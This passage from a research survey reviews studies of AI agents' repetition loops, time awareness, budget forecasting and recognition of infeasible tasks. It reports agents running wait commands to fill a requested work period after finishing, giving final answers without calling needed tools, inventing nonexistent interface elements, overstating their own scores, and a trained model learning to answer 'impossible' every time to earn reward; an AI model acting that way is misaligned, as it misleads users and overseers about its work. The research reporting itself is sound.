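Chen and colleagues also tested whether training can reduce the repetition. They collected cases in which an agent repeated itself and later did something else, and trained the model to prefer the later action. With a harness that summarized older text, the share of Qwen3-8B's runs containing a pointless repeat fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but its success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. The larger Qwen3-32B also repeated itself less, and its success rate rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Perhaps a more capable model has better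 alternatives once it stops repeating itself.

Experiments on much larger models have mostly studied wrong answers instead of failed tool calls. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put an earlier wrong answer into the conversation and asked the question again. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro performed up to 38% worse in mathematics and up to 40% worse in coding, partly because they repeated the wrong answer. Nobody told the models that the answer was wrong, so the setup resembles Gumaan's neutral acknowledgement. The results show that large models copy their mistakes, but the experiment didn't test whether an error message would stop them.

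Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did test that in *Contextual Drag*. They gave 11 models one or two failed solutions to a problem and told them to check each one, then solve the problem themselves. On 13 hard problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, a single failed solution cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B from 52% to 19%. GPT-5, since superseded, fell from 88% to 82%, and on another set of problems it did slightly better with the failed solution than without. Marking the solution as incorrect and warning against copying it did not generally restore accuracy. In an arithmetic puzzle, the models' new solutions were also closer in structure to the failed one than solutions written from scratch were. In the same way, a failed attempt could draw an agent back toward the same approach even if the agent never repeats the exact call.

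*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found a related effect in long sequences of simple steps, where a model's earlier errors led to further errors. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), this happened in Qwen3 models of every size from 4 to 32 billion parameters, but disappeared when they reasoned before answering. Showing a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model only its most recent turns also helped. This is compatible with Gumaan's finding about deletion, because each turn in the Gemma task posed a new step and the model never faced the same text twice, whereas an agent retrying a failed operation can.

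### Loops inside a model's reasoning

Models can also get stuck before they make any tool call. Reasoning models write long workings before they answer, and sometimes repeat one passage until they run out of tokens. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg et al., 2025) tested several such models on competition mathematics problems and counted a response as a loop if the same passage appeared at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of responses and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family in 37%. Harder problems usually caused more loops.

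One explanation from Pipis and colleagues doesn't involve copying. Suppose that in a model's training examples the writer makes progress 70% of the time and starts over 30% of the time. If the model cannot tell which of five ways forward is right, it divides the 70% among them and gives each 14%. Starting over, at 30%, is then the most probable single action, so greedy decoding always chooses it. They produced this behavior in a small model trained to find paths through a network. The same arithmetic could apply to a coding agent, since rerunning a test is one obvious action while the right fix may be one of many.

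They also found that a model tends to favor the same wrong options each time it returns to a decision. Its second choice often stayed the same too, even though it never wrote that choice down, so copying could not be the whole cause. Once a loop had started, the model became more confident with each repetition, much as in the 2022 work on repeated sentences. Random sampling reduced the loops but did not fix the underlying errors. In one version of the path-finding task, the model's answers averaged 67 tokens with random sampling, compared with 25 for a perfect learner.

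*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) presents 700 problems designed to provoke loops. Among models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7% of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.3% when allowed to reason at length, compared with 62% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Unlike Pipis and colleagues, Duan and colleagues report no clear link between looping and model size, but their figures suggest that the effect of size depends on the kind of loop. From Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-32B, loops of repeated statements fell from 10.4% to 4.3%, while loops of repeated digits in long calculations rose from 18.9% to 26.4%.

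Loops of statements often began when the model could not find a solution but did not end its attempt. It first repeated the same ideas in different words, and later began to repeat the wording itself. Duan and colleagues could often predict such loops from changes in the model's internal activity before any text had repeated. A harness that compares only the text of successive calls would miss this early stage.

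## Timing experiments: whether agents know and control how long they work

A growing transcript might itself tell a model that time is passing. On given hardware, each token takes roughly the same time to generate, so the amount of text could serve as a clock. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, express the idea as

$$T_{\text{wall}} = T_{\text{tok}} \times V,$$

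where $T_{\text{tok}}$ is the number of tokens, $V$ is the time per token and $T_{\text{wall}}$ is the time that passes on an ordinary clock.

To see whether models make this connection, Wang and colleagues showed six open models 300 pairs of chatbot answers and asked which answer in each pair had taken longer to generate. The prompt stated that a single model had written both at a constant speed, so the longer answer was correct. The models chose it 67% to 92% of the time. Another version of the prompt gave the token counts and added timestamps showing that the longer answer had taken less time. Qwen2.5-7B followed the timestamps in only 13% of cases and Qwen2.5-72B in 49%, while QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, followed them in 99%.

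Some models also adapted when they could see a countdown. In a game on an eight-by-eight grid, a model had to reach a bomb before it exploded, and every 500 tokens of reasoning used up about five seconds. Two of the four models in this test wrote less and less reasoning as time ran out. A third model wrote little from the start and hardly changed.

However, text length is a poor measure of elapsed time for an agent waiting on a tool, because a long wait can add almost no text to the transcript.

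### Forecasting and recalling short tasks

Garikaparthi asked models to predict how long they themselves would take on 68 tasks, from writing a "hello world" program to building a text-matching engine, and compared the forecasts with the actual times. GPT-5's median forecast was 6.1 times too long, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times too long. Both models tended to give times that would suit a person, such as a minute or two for a task that took them a few seconds. The forecasts of two small open models were too short on average and had no clear relation to the actual times.

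GPT-5's forecasts rose somewhat with the true duration, perhaps because it judged time by difficulty. To test this, Garikaparthi chose 11 pairs of tasks in which the one labeled harder finished sooner. In one pair, a standard beginner's programming exercise took 4.7 seconds, while swapping two variables, labeled as easier, took 20.3 seconds. GPT-5 picked the slower task in only 2 of the 11 pairs. Random guessing would score that low about 3% of the time. This evidence is weaker than it appears from that figure, because in four of the pairs the two tasks differed by less than a second.

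Garikaparthi also gave the models six longer jobs with tools, such as debugging a project with several files. GPT-5 completed all six in 41 to 75 seconds each. GPT-4o completed two, and four of its runs lasted just over ten minutes. When asked afterwards how long those four had taken, it answered 30 seconds or less. They appear to be the four failures, and their nearly equal lengths suggest that a time limit ended them. If so, GPT-4o's estimates were furthest off in the runs where accuracy mattered most. But the question restated the task and quoted the model's output without any timestamps, so GPT-4o had little information from which to estimate the time.

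Telling a model about its errors helped only partly. After GPT-5 was told that it had overestimated the duration of one task by a factor of 4.2, its average overestimate fell from 13.2 times on the first five tasks to 2.3 times on five new ones. The tasks differed, so the feedback may not account for the whole improvement.

### When timestamps are in the transcript

If models lack only information about time, adding timestamps should fix their decisions. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested this with TicToc, a dataset of 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios, including stock trading, reservations and published regulations. Each conversation ends with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier tool result or by calling the tool again. The agent needs to call the tool again for an hour-old stock price, but probably not for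 an hour-old regulation.

They made three versions of every conversation, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question, and asked at least five people per version whether the agent should call the tool. They kept the 3,016 cases in which people clearly preferred one choice. A model's score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of needed calls it made} + \text{share of unneeded calls it avoided}\right).$$

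A model that always calls the tool scores 50%, and so does one that never calls it or guesses at random.

Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%. Most models reacted to the timestamps by calling tools more often, whether or not a call was needed. Specific timestamps appeared in the Qwen3 models' written reasoning less than 4% of the time, so these models mostly overlooked them.

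In one type of TicToc conversation, which closely resembles a retry, an action such as a booking fails and the user later asks for it again. Whether it makes sense to try again depends on how long ago the first attempt failed and how quickly the situation changes. The overall scores combine this type with the others, but they suggest that a model may judge this poorly even when it can see the times of both the failure and the new request.

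Cheng and colleagues found that a general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples clearly helped o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models that OpenAI released in 2025, but did little for most other models.

Newer models have a related problem. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an assistant a clock it could call to find the date and a record of a medical check-up on May 6, with instructions to fast and rest beforehand. The user came back on June 5 and asked how to plan the evening. Across five models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5, assistants reliably called the clock and often noted in their reasoning that the check-up date had passed, yet many still told the user to prepare for it.

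When Su and colleagues then stated the current date in the prompt, the assistants made the mistake less often. Adding a note that the date of the appointment had already passed eliminated it. Missing information can't explain these errors, because the assistants had been able to look up the date all along. They had often drawn the right conclusion from it but failed to apply that conclusion in their advice.

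### Negotiating against a deadline

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) gave pairs of agents 240, 300 or 360 seconds to agree on a job offer covering salary, vacation and five other issues. In one condition, the agents learned the time limit only at the start. In the other, each message also included the number of seconds left.

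With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, 12 of 300 negotiations (4%) ended in a deal when the agents had only the initial time limit, compared with 97 of 300 (32%) when they had the countdown. The offers were about equally good in both conditions, but the agents were more willing to accept them with the countdown. After adjusting for the deadline and the value of the offer, the odds of acceptance were 6.4 times as high.

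When agents using the same model had a limit of five to nine turns instead of a number of seconds, they reached a deal at least 98% of the time. A turn limit is easier to follow because each turn is visible in the transcript and uses the same amount of the budget.

The agents without a countdown could have worked out most of the elapsed time. They were told that the simulation counted speech at 150 words per minute, and they exchanged an average of 627 words per negotiation, or just over four minutes of speech. In a follow-up, Sehgal and colleagues told agents to estimate the elapsed and remaining time before each action, but still gave them no clock. The table shows how often the agents reached a deal.

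| Model | Time limit stated once | Told to estimate the time | Countdown at every turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

GPT-5.1-chat-latest did even better with its own time estimates than with an exact countdown, so its main problem was that it didn't take time into account unless prompted. GPT-5-mini benefited from the countdown but not from making estimates. So the same behavior can have different causes in different models.

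Repeating the original time limit at every turn helped less than the countdown for all three models. For GPT-5.1-chat-latest, a message that the deadline was approaching and the agent should act with urgency worked better than the countdown, although it contained no number. As in the check-up example, the model did better when told what the remaining time implied. Given only "137 seconds left", it didn't reliably respond by accepting a reasonable offer.

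The countdown produced a statistically clear improvement in only five of the ten model configurations that Sehgal and colleagues tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never reached a deal in any condition, so its results don't show whether it had trouble with time or with negotiating.

### Working for a requested time

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) is the most direct test of whether current agents can control how long they work. It uses 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, including science questions, programming, office work and AI research. Each task ends with an added request to work for a full period, such as 20 minutes, and to do as well as possible in that time.

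Each agent attempted each task three times in separate sessions, with a different requested time in each. The requested times usually increased by a factor of four, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes, and ranged from one minute to 60 hours across all tasks. The experimenters turned off the benchmarks' own time limits and used a hidden limit that ended a run only at twice the longest time requested for that task. A timer outside the agent's working environment measured each run. The agents could check the time with ordinary computer commands or a clock tool that the experimenters supplied.

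The main experiment compared three agents. Claude Fable 5.1 ran in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ran in OpenAI's Codex. A run counted as on time if its length was within 5% of the requested duration.

| Agent | On time | Too early | Too late | Typical deviation | Increase in working time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86× | 1.9× |
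| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77× | 5.0× |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18× | 12.1× |

The typical deviation treats running for twice the requested time and half of it as equally large errors. If run $i$ lasts $T_i$ and the request was $R_i$, then over $N$ runs it is

$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\ln\frac{T_i}{R_i}\right|\right).$$

A perfect timekeeper scores 1. Most of Astra's misses were small overruns on a task's shortest request. A single slow step can make a run late when the request is only 75 seconds.

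Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked for longer working times on harder tasks, which take longer anyway, so an agent that ignored the request would still appear to follow it. The last column therefore compares runs of the same task. Within a task, they modeled working time as proportional to $R^{\beta}$. A $\beta$ of 1 means that an agent works twice as long when asked to, and 0 means that the request makes no difference. The estimates were 0.24 for Fable, 0.58 for Sol and 0.90 for Astra.

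Fable mostly took as long as the task seemed to need. On a given task, it usually ran over the shortest time requested and stopped early on the longest, typically after about 30% of that time. It followed time requests better on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve. On one optimization problem, it worked for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked for 10, 40 and 150.

### Swapping the harnesses

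Fable ran in Claude Code, a different harness from the other two agents, so the harness might have caused the difference. An earlier post on the project, *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, had reported that the harness also determines how long agents run. To separate the effects of model and harness, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 of the tasks, with requested durations of up to 80 minutes. The table gives $\beta$ for each combination.

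| Model | In Claude Code | In Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.78 | 0.92 |

Changing the model made a difference of about 0.7, while changing the harness made a difference of about 0.15. The harness still had some influence on punctuality, as Astra finished 61% of these runs on time in Codex but only 27% in Claude Code. Part of that drop may be due to the service used for the swapped runs, because Astra was also on time less often when it used that service in Codex.

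An agent can follow a clock and still be very late. In one run, Fable was asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question but thought for ten minutes before checking the time. Its stated reason for checking was to pace itself against the requested 1.25 minutes, but it didn't answer until 15 minutes into the run. On the two hardest questions chosen for the swap, Fable counted the requested time from its first clock check in both harnesses. Its earlier thinking had left no timestamp for it to read. This suggests that the model needs a time reading from the start of the task as well as access to a clock.

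### Sleeping until time is up

An agent can end on time without working for the whole period. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of on-time runs on practical tasks rather than exam-style questions. In 11 of its 49 runs, Astra was still changing the result or running a necessary job near the end. In 24, it rechecked earlier work. In the other 14, it appeared to finish and then ran a command that made the computer wait until the requested time was nearly up. Sol did the same in 3 of 13 runs. Fable was still working near the end of all four of its runs.

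Most of these runs came from three benchmarks, so the percentages may not apply to other kinds of work. In a wider set of 158 Astra runs, including questions, 9% contained such a wait and 47% ended in rechecking, though rechecking can be useful.

The extra time usually did not improve the result. The longest time requested for a task was typically 16 times the shortest, but the score was the same at both for nearly two-thirds of tasks and rose for about a quarter. For example, Fable scored 36% on one computer-use task when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

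Astra followed instructions about time closely, but it was expensive to run. At list prices, its 666 runs cost about \$12,000, compared with \$9,000 for Fable's and \$3,000 for Sol's. Prices per token differ between the models, so these totals don't measure the cost of timekeeping alone.

### Forecasts and memory in current agents

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked the three agents how long each task would take, then had them do it in a separate session with no requested time. Most forecasts were too high, as in Garikaparthi's study, but the errors were smaller relative to the length of the tasks. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three agents, while the median working time was 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 2.6 for Fable, 2.9 for Astra and 3.8 for Sol.

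Astra was therefore much better at working for a requested time than at predicting how long it would need. An agent can follow a time request by checking the clock and adjusting as it works, but it has to get a forecast right before it starts. Deciding whether to continue with a failing task also depends on a forecast.

Agents found it easier to estimate how long a run had taken after it finished, provided that the transcript contained signs of time. They did this for 23 tasks, and their transcripts included log timestamps, file dates and reported test durations. Sol's typical error was only a factor of 1.07. The estimates changed little when the agents had no tools and could only read the transcript.

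The experimenters then removed the timestamps and other time cues. Sol's typical error grew to a factor of 5.38, and Fable's and Astra's grew to about 2.6. Astra at first declined to give a number in 29 of 46 cases, which is reasonable without those cues.

Most of the increase for Sol and Astra came from ten short science questions. Without these, the typical errors were 1.7 for Sol, 1.4 for Astra and 2.0 for Fable, so the agents could still judge longer runs fairly well from what they had done. This version of the transcript also left out the models' encrypted reasoning, which may have made the task harder in other ways.

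The three agents thus have no internal clock, but they can read time from their surroundings. In the ten-minute runs, GPT-4o, an older model, had no timestamps to consult when it answered. A current agent with normal logs could probably give a close estimate if asked.

### Why keeping time is different from giving up

AgentTime did not test whether an agent abandons a failing task, and its instruction to work for the full period discourages stopping early. Astra worked on one science question for about 84 seconds when asked for 75, and for 20.2 minutes when asked for 20. If it followed the 20-minute request as closely on an infeasible task, it would spend all 20 minutes on it. An instruction to spend no more than a certain time, or to stop when further work is unlikely to help, would test a different behavior.

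The instruction also made time part of the task. Agents rarely bring up time on their own. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 665 runs in which seven models worked on research and engineering tasks with time budgets of 2 to 12 hours. The agents checked the clock in only 10% of runs. They chose to stop in 66% of runs, usually with most of their time unused, and only 3% of the final messages in those runs mentioned time.

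Agents tended to stop soon after submitting a version of their work, whether or not it had improved their score. The last version before a stop was a new best only 26% of the time. Zheng and colleagues compared these runs with others by the same model on the same task that had similar scores at that point but kept going. The runs that continued gained another 4.8 points out of 100 by the deadline.

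Stopping too early and persisting without regard to time or cost could both come from a habit of stopping after delivering something. An agent with this habit may stop while more work would still improve the result. On an infeasible task, it may have nothing to deliver and so may never reach its usual stopping point. The study can't confirm the explanation for infeasible tasks, because nearly every version that the agents saved received a score.

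Agents also have difficulty waiting. Microsoft describes tasks in which an agent should watch for an outside event, such as concert tickets going on sale. Reloading the page can't make the sale start sooner, but agents tend either to keep refreshing, which uses tokens each time, or to give up after a few attempts. The command that Astra used to pass the time would be the right choice here, and also during a temporary server fault.

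A clock doesn't show whether an agent is in that situation or working on a task it will never complete. To find out, the agent has to judge its own progress, and this judgment was also unreliable in early trials for AgentTime. Sol and Claude Opus 5 each tried to rebuild the programming language PHP from scratch and then estimated their scores. Both recognized that the work had gone badly but still guessed around 70%. The actual scores were 7% and 14.5%.

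## Budget experiments: whether agents can tell that a task is lost

An agent deciding whether to abandon a task needs to estimate what finishing would cost and whether it can finish at all. Lin and colleagues tested both abilities in *BAGEN* and showed each model a record of its own spending, so a lack of spending information can't explain the errors they found.

They tested Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 Instant and Qwen3-235B in four environments:

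| Environment | Task | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Push two boxes onto targets in a grid, without being able to pull them back | 2,500 tokens |
| Search-R1 | Answer questions that need several searches | 3,500 tokens |
| SWE-bench | Repair software | The median token use of the model's own runs |
| Warehouse | Reach a cash target in the simulated business | Separate limits on weeks, storage and dollars |

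The researchers first recorded each model working through the tasks without enforcing the budget. They then replayed each recording to the same model, one turn at a time. At each turn, they told the model what the run had used so far and what the budget was, then asked how much more the task would need. The model could give a range or answer "impossible", which meant that the run could no longer succeed within the budget, even if it could with more money.

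The answers had no effect on the recorded runs. Lin and colleagues chose this design because answering takes tokens, which would have added to the cost the model was trying to predict. With this design, they measured how models answer when asked, not whether a working agent would raise the question unprompted.

For runs that succeeded, the score rewards narrow ranges that turn out to be right. If the true remaining cost is $R_k$ and the model's range runs from $L$ to $H$, the score is

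$$\max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{H-L}{R_k}\right)$$

when the range contains $R_k$, and zero otherwise. If a run still needs 1,000 tokens, a range of 800 to 1,200 scores 0.6, and a range of 500 to 1,500 scores nothing.

### Optimism until the budget is nearly gone

In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. In the timing experiments, by contrast, most forecasts of working time were too long. The models' cost ranges were also often wrong. The best result came from Gemini in the warehouse, where 50.2% of its ranges contained the true value. On software repairs, the share went from 6.5% for Qwen to 44.3% for GPT-5.2.

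On runs that eventually failed, the models still answered that success was feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was gone. Their answers changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run. By then, a model that has used 2,300 of its 2,500 tokens may answer "impossible" just because so few remain, even if it hasn't detected that its approach to the puzzle is hopeless. The experiment doesn't separate these two reasons.

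The models did more than extrapolate from past use, but their forecasts weren't always much better for it. If a run has used $C_k$ in $k$ turns out of $T$, the simplest forecast of its remaining use is $C_k(T/k-1)$. In the warehouse, the models mostly predicted storage space better than this formula did, especially early on, but the formula often predicted dollars spent about as well as the models.

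Models that were better at a task weren't reliably better at judging its cost. On the search questions, Opus succeeded most often, at 75.8%, but only 23.1% of its estimated ranges contained the true cost. Sonnet succeeded 71.1% of the time, and 36.5% of its ranges contained the true cost. Seeing more of a run didn't reliably help models separate feasible from impossible cases. On a 100-point measure of this ability, Gemini's score on Sokoban rose from 40.0 when only its first judgments were counted to 61.9 when its judgments at all turns were counted. Qwen's score on software repairs fell from 47.6 to 35.1.

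Studies of models' confidence support the same conclusion. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models, after each tool call in a software repair, to estimate their chance of success. The models were overconfident, and in related tests many did not learn from experience recorded in their own context, although Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 did. A model that doesn't learn in this way resembles the agent in the worked example that knows the price of every attempt but never lowers its estimate of success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that agents that had seen a finished solution judged its chance of success less accurately than agents that had seen only the task.

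Lin and colleagues restricted the models' reasoning by turning it off for GPT-5.2, setting it to low for the others and capping responses at 800 tokens. All five models also have newer successors, so the exact error rates may not apply to current agents.

### What stopping at the first "impossible" would save

Even late warnings can be useful. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the harness had ended each run the first time the model answered "impossible":

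| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs stopped early | False alarms, as a share of judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 124 of 215 | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 123 of 221 | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 101 of 183 | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 38.8% | 140 of 306 | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 62 of 169 | 2.2% |

The rule would have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

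Much of the saving comes from the warehouse, where the rule saved between 42% and 91%. The researchers had made half of the warehouse targets unreachable, some by a wide margin, to test both kinds of judgment. On software repairs, the savings ranged from 7% for Qwen to 51% for Gemini. On the search questions, three of the five models saved nothing because the runs usually ended before any warning.

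The warehouse also produced 97% of the false alarms. Its published false-alarm rates seem too low because they appear to include judgments about unreachable targets, where a false alarm can't occur. GPT-5.2 raised 176 false alarms in 1,279 judgments, or 13.8%. If about half of those judgments concerned reachable targets, it wrongly gave up in roughly 28% of that half. On software repairs, no model raised a false alarm, and GPT-5.2 still caught 12 of its 27 failing runs.

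These savings don't account for the extra processing needed to ask the question. If a harness asked the working model at every turn, the model would have to read the whole transcript an extra time each turn. No one tested whether an agent that answers "impossible" would then stop by itself. It may not, because agents only partly followed their own judgments in the comparison of search decisions in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*.

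### Training a model to recognize failure

Lin and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on an easier version of Sokoban with a single box. They showed it 794 examples with correct answers, then tested it on 380 positions, half of them impossible to solve within the budget. Its accuracy at telling solvable positions from impossible ones rose from 25.5% to about 90%.

The starting score makes the gain look larger than it is, because the model would have scored 50% by answering "impossible" every time. Lin and colleagues infer that the model already had the ability and lacked only the right answer format, but it could equally have learned from the examples how to recognize a lost task. Either way, a score near 90% shows that the transcript contained enough information for a small model to judge whether a task was lost.

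Predicting the remaining cost was harder. At first, 10.5% of the model's ranges contained the true value. After the examples and a further round of reinforcement learning, the best-balanced version reached 47%, and the midpoints of its ranges were typically off by 28%. Other versions' ranges contained the true value more than 90% of the time, but only because the model had learned to make them about 2,000 tokens wide in a game with a budget of 2,500.

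Reinforcement learning failed when the researchers skipped the examples. To discourage giving up, they gave 0.2 points for a correct "impossible" and up to 1.8 for an accurate range. The model still learned to answer "impossible" every time, because it could rarely produce a good range at that stage and the smaller reward was easier to earn reliably.

The success on Sokoban also didn't extend to software repair, where the same model reached 28.9% accuracy after similar training and gave no usable ranges. A model trained on one game or search task kept only 17% to 36% of its score when the researchers moved it to another.

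Training can also make an agent's stated confidence more accurate. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded an agent in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, when the confidence it stated at each step matched the eventual outcome. The average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. It learned to recognize from the first step which tasks it would fail, but had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Such an agent could decline hopeless tasks, but would be less able to tell when to drop its current approach and start over.

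### Tasks with a missing tool

Budgets make some tasks impossible only because money runs out. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, studied tasks that no budget could rescue, because the agent lacked a tool it needed. Their method, FeasiGen, begins with ordinary tasks that have a fixed list of tools. They had GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 complete each task, and noted the set of tools that each model used. If these sets are $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$, the critical tools are the ones in all three:

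$$C = S_1 \cap S_2 \cap S_3.$$

Removing $C$ from the list makes the task infeasible, unless another tool can do the same job. The method made 1,036 of the 2,327 original tasks infeasible. Two people checked a sample of 283 and confirmed that 94.7% were infeasible.

Before each task, the instructions required the model to assess whether the available tools were sufficient. If they weren't, it had to reply STOP and name what was missing, without trying a workaround. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a model stops on its own, and an agent without such instructions might carry on more often.

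The table shows five of the nine models Cheng and colleagues tested. The middle column gives the share of infeasible tasks that each model kept working on, averaged over the four task datasets.

| Model | Carried on with infeasible tasks | Completed original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.7% | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 59.6% |
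| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.9% | 57.9% |

The two models that stopped most reliably on infeasible tasks also completed the fewest feasible ones. They may have given up on some tasks they could have done, but the published figures don't separate false stops from other failures.

Longer tasks were harder to judge. One dataset contains customer-service conversations for shops and airlines, in which the agent makes a series of tool calls that depend on one another. Seven of the nine models continued with more than two-thirds of the infeasible tasks in this dataset, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash continued with 99.1% of them.

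Models used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens when they carried on as when they stopped. GPT-5.5 used about 1,300 tokens when it stopped and 6,000 when it didn't. These amounts are small, and no run lasted more than ten turns. Cheng and colleagues examined 100 cases by hand, and in 91 the model had given a final answer without calling any of the required tools. They suspect that some models had memorized answers from the public datasets. Most of these errors were therefore unsupported answers rather than endless retries, although both begin with the same failure to recognize that something essential is missing.

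More reasoning helped two mid-sized Qwen models, which each carried on about 15 percentage points less often. It made the largest Qwen model slightly worse because, instead of stopping, the model tended to suggest outside services for the user to try. Size alone had no consistent effect. Larger Qwen models stopped more often, while the largest Llama 3.1 model stopped less often than the 70-billion-parameter version.

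The biggest improvement came from dividing the work between two models, a planner that lists the steps and an executor that carries them out. DeepSeek-V4-Pro carried on with 54.6% of infeasible tasks when it worked alone, but with only 17.5% when GPT-5.5 planned for it. Much of that drop could come from GPT-5.5 being better at recognizing infeasible tasks, since it carried on with only 23.5% of them when it worked alone. The reverse arrangement is better evidence that dividing the work helps, because with DeepSeek planning and GPT-5.5 executing, the rate was 7.3%, lower than either model achieved alone. A planner has to work out which tools a task needs before anyone calls one, which may make a missing tool easier to notice.

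However, Cheng and colleagues ran these pairs only on infeasible tasks, so a planner that rejected every task would have had a perfect score. Their combined measure for the pairs doesn't show whether the planner can tell infeasible tasks from feasible ones, because it uses the success rate the executor had when working alone and so assumes that the planner never rejects a feasible task.

### Puzzles with no solution

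*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) measured both errors by giving models 50 planning tasks in plain language, such as stacking blocks, delivering packages and assigning hospital beds. A formal model of each task determined which actions were legal and whether a solution existed. Ten tasks had no solution, including a delivery task in which the researchers had removed the only truck in the destination city.

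The models could declare a task unsolvable, but did so in only 32 of 360 attempts at unsolvable tasks (8.9%). They wrongly declared a task unsolvable in only 1 of 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks. For models that planned without acting, more than half of the correct declarations were about a single puzzle, in which a robot had no way to pick up a ball.

Agents that acted step by step recognized 10 of 120 unsolvable cases, no better than models that wrote a complete plan first, which recognized 22 of 240. Agents with a second model call to criticize each proposed action recognized none.

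This experiment is better evidence about agents' judgment than about their persistence. An illegal action ended the run, and about nine in ten of the agents' misses ended that way, long before the agent could have started to retry endlessly. The researchers also deliberately chose older models that don't reason at length, from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 families. Still, these models almost never gave up on a solvable task, so they could have been much more willing to stop without wrongly abandoning many.

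An earlier test, *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), came closer to observing agents persist. It froze agents at points where their surroundings showed that the goal was unreachable, for instance because a form lacked the field they had to fill in. Depending on the model, 35% to 65% of the next actions relied on something that wasn't there, such as an invented button. In other cases the agent invented nothing but kept looking without reporting the problem.

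### Stopping too soon and too late

A fair test of whether agents can tell that a task is lost has to count both continuing a lost task and giving up on one the agent could have finished as errors. If it counted only one, an agent could avoid that error by always giving up or never giving up. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. The agent should complete one task in each pair and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. It gets credit for a pair only if it handles both correctly, so always acting and always refusing both score zero, and choosing at random whether to act scores at most 25%.

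Across 17 models, agents acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and correctly held back on 59.1% of those they shouldn't have. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, made the right choice on both tasks in 59.5% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 59.4% and was the only model better at holding back than at acting. Models that could do a task were no more likely to recognize when they shouldn't do it.

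Some of these problems, such as conflicting evidence, appeared only after the agent had started work. In 74% of the failures of this kind, the agent had already seen the problem in a tool's output and went ahead anyway, so missing information can't explain those cases. Some of the recorded failures to hold back, however, were failures of reporting. In 17.8% of the cases where an agent should have held back, it took no harmful action but never said it was declining, which Liu and colleagues counted as a failure.

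In one category, an essential tool stopped working, which is similar to what an agent faces when deciding whether to retry. The strongest models did well here. Counting only the pairs in which a model completed the feasible half, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 held back on the infeasible half every time, Opus 4.7 did so 96% of the time, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so 31% of the time. A clear tool failure is apparently much easier to recognize than an approach that is failing gradually.

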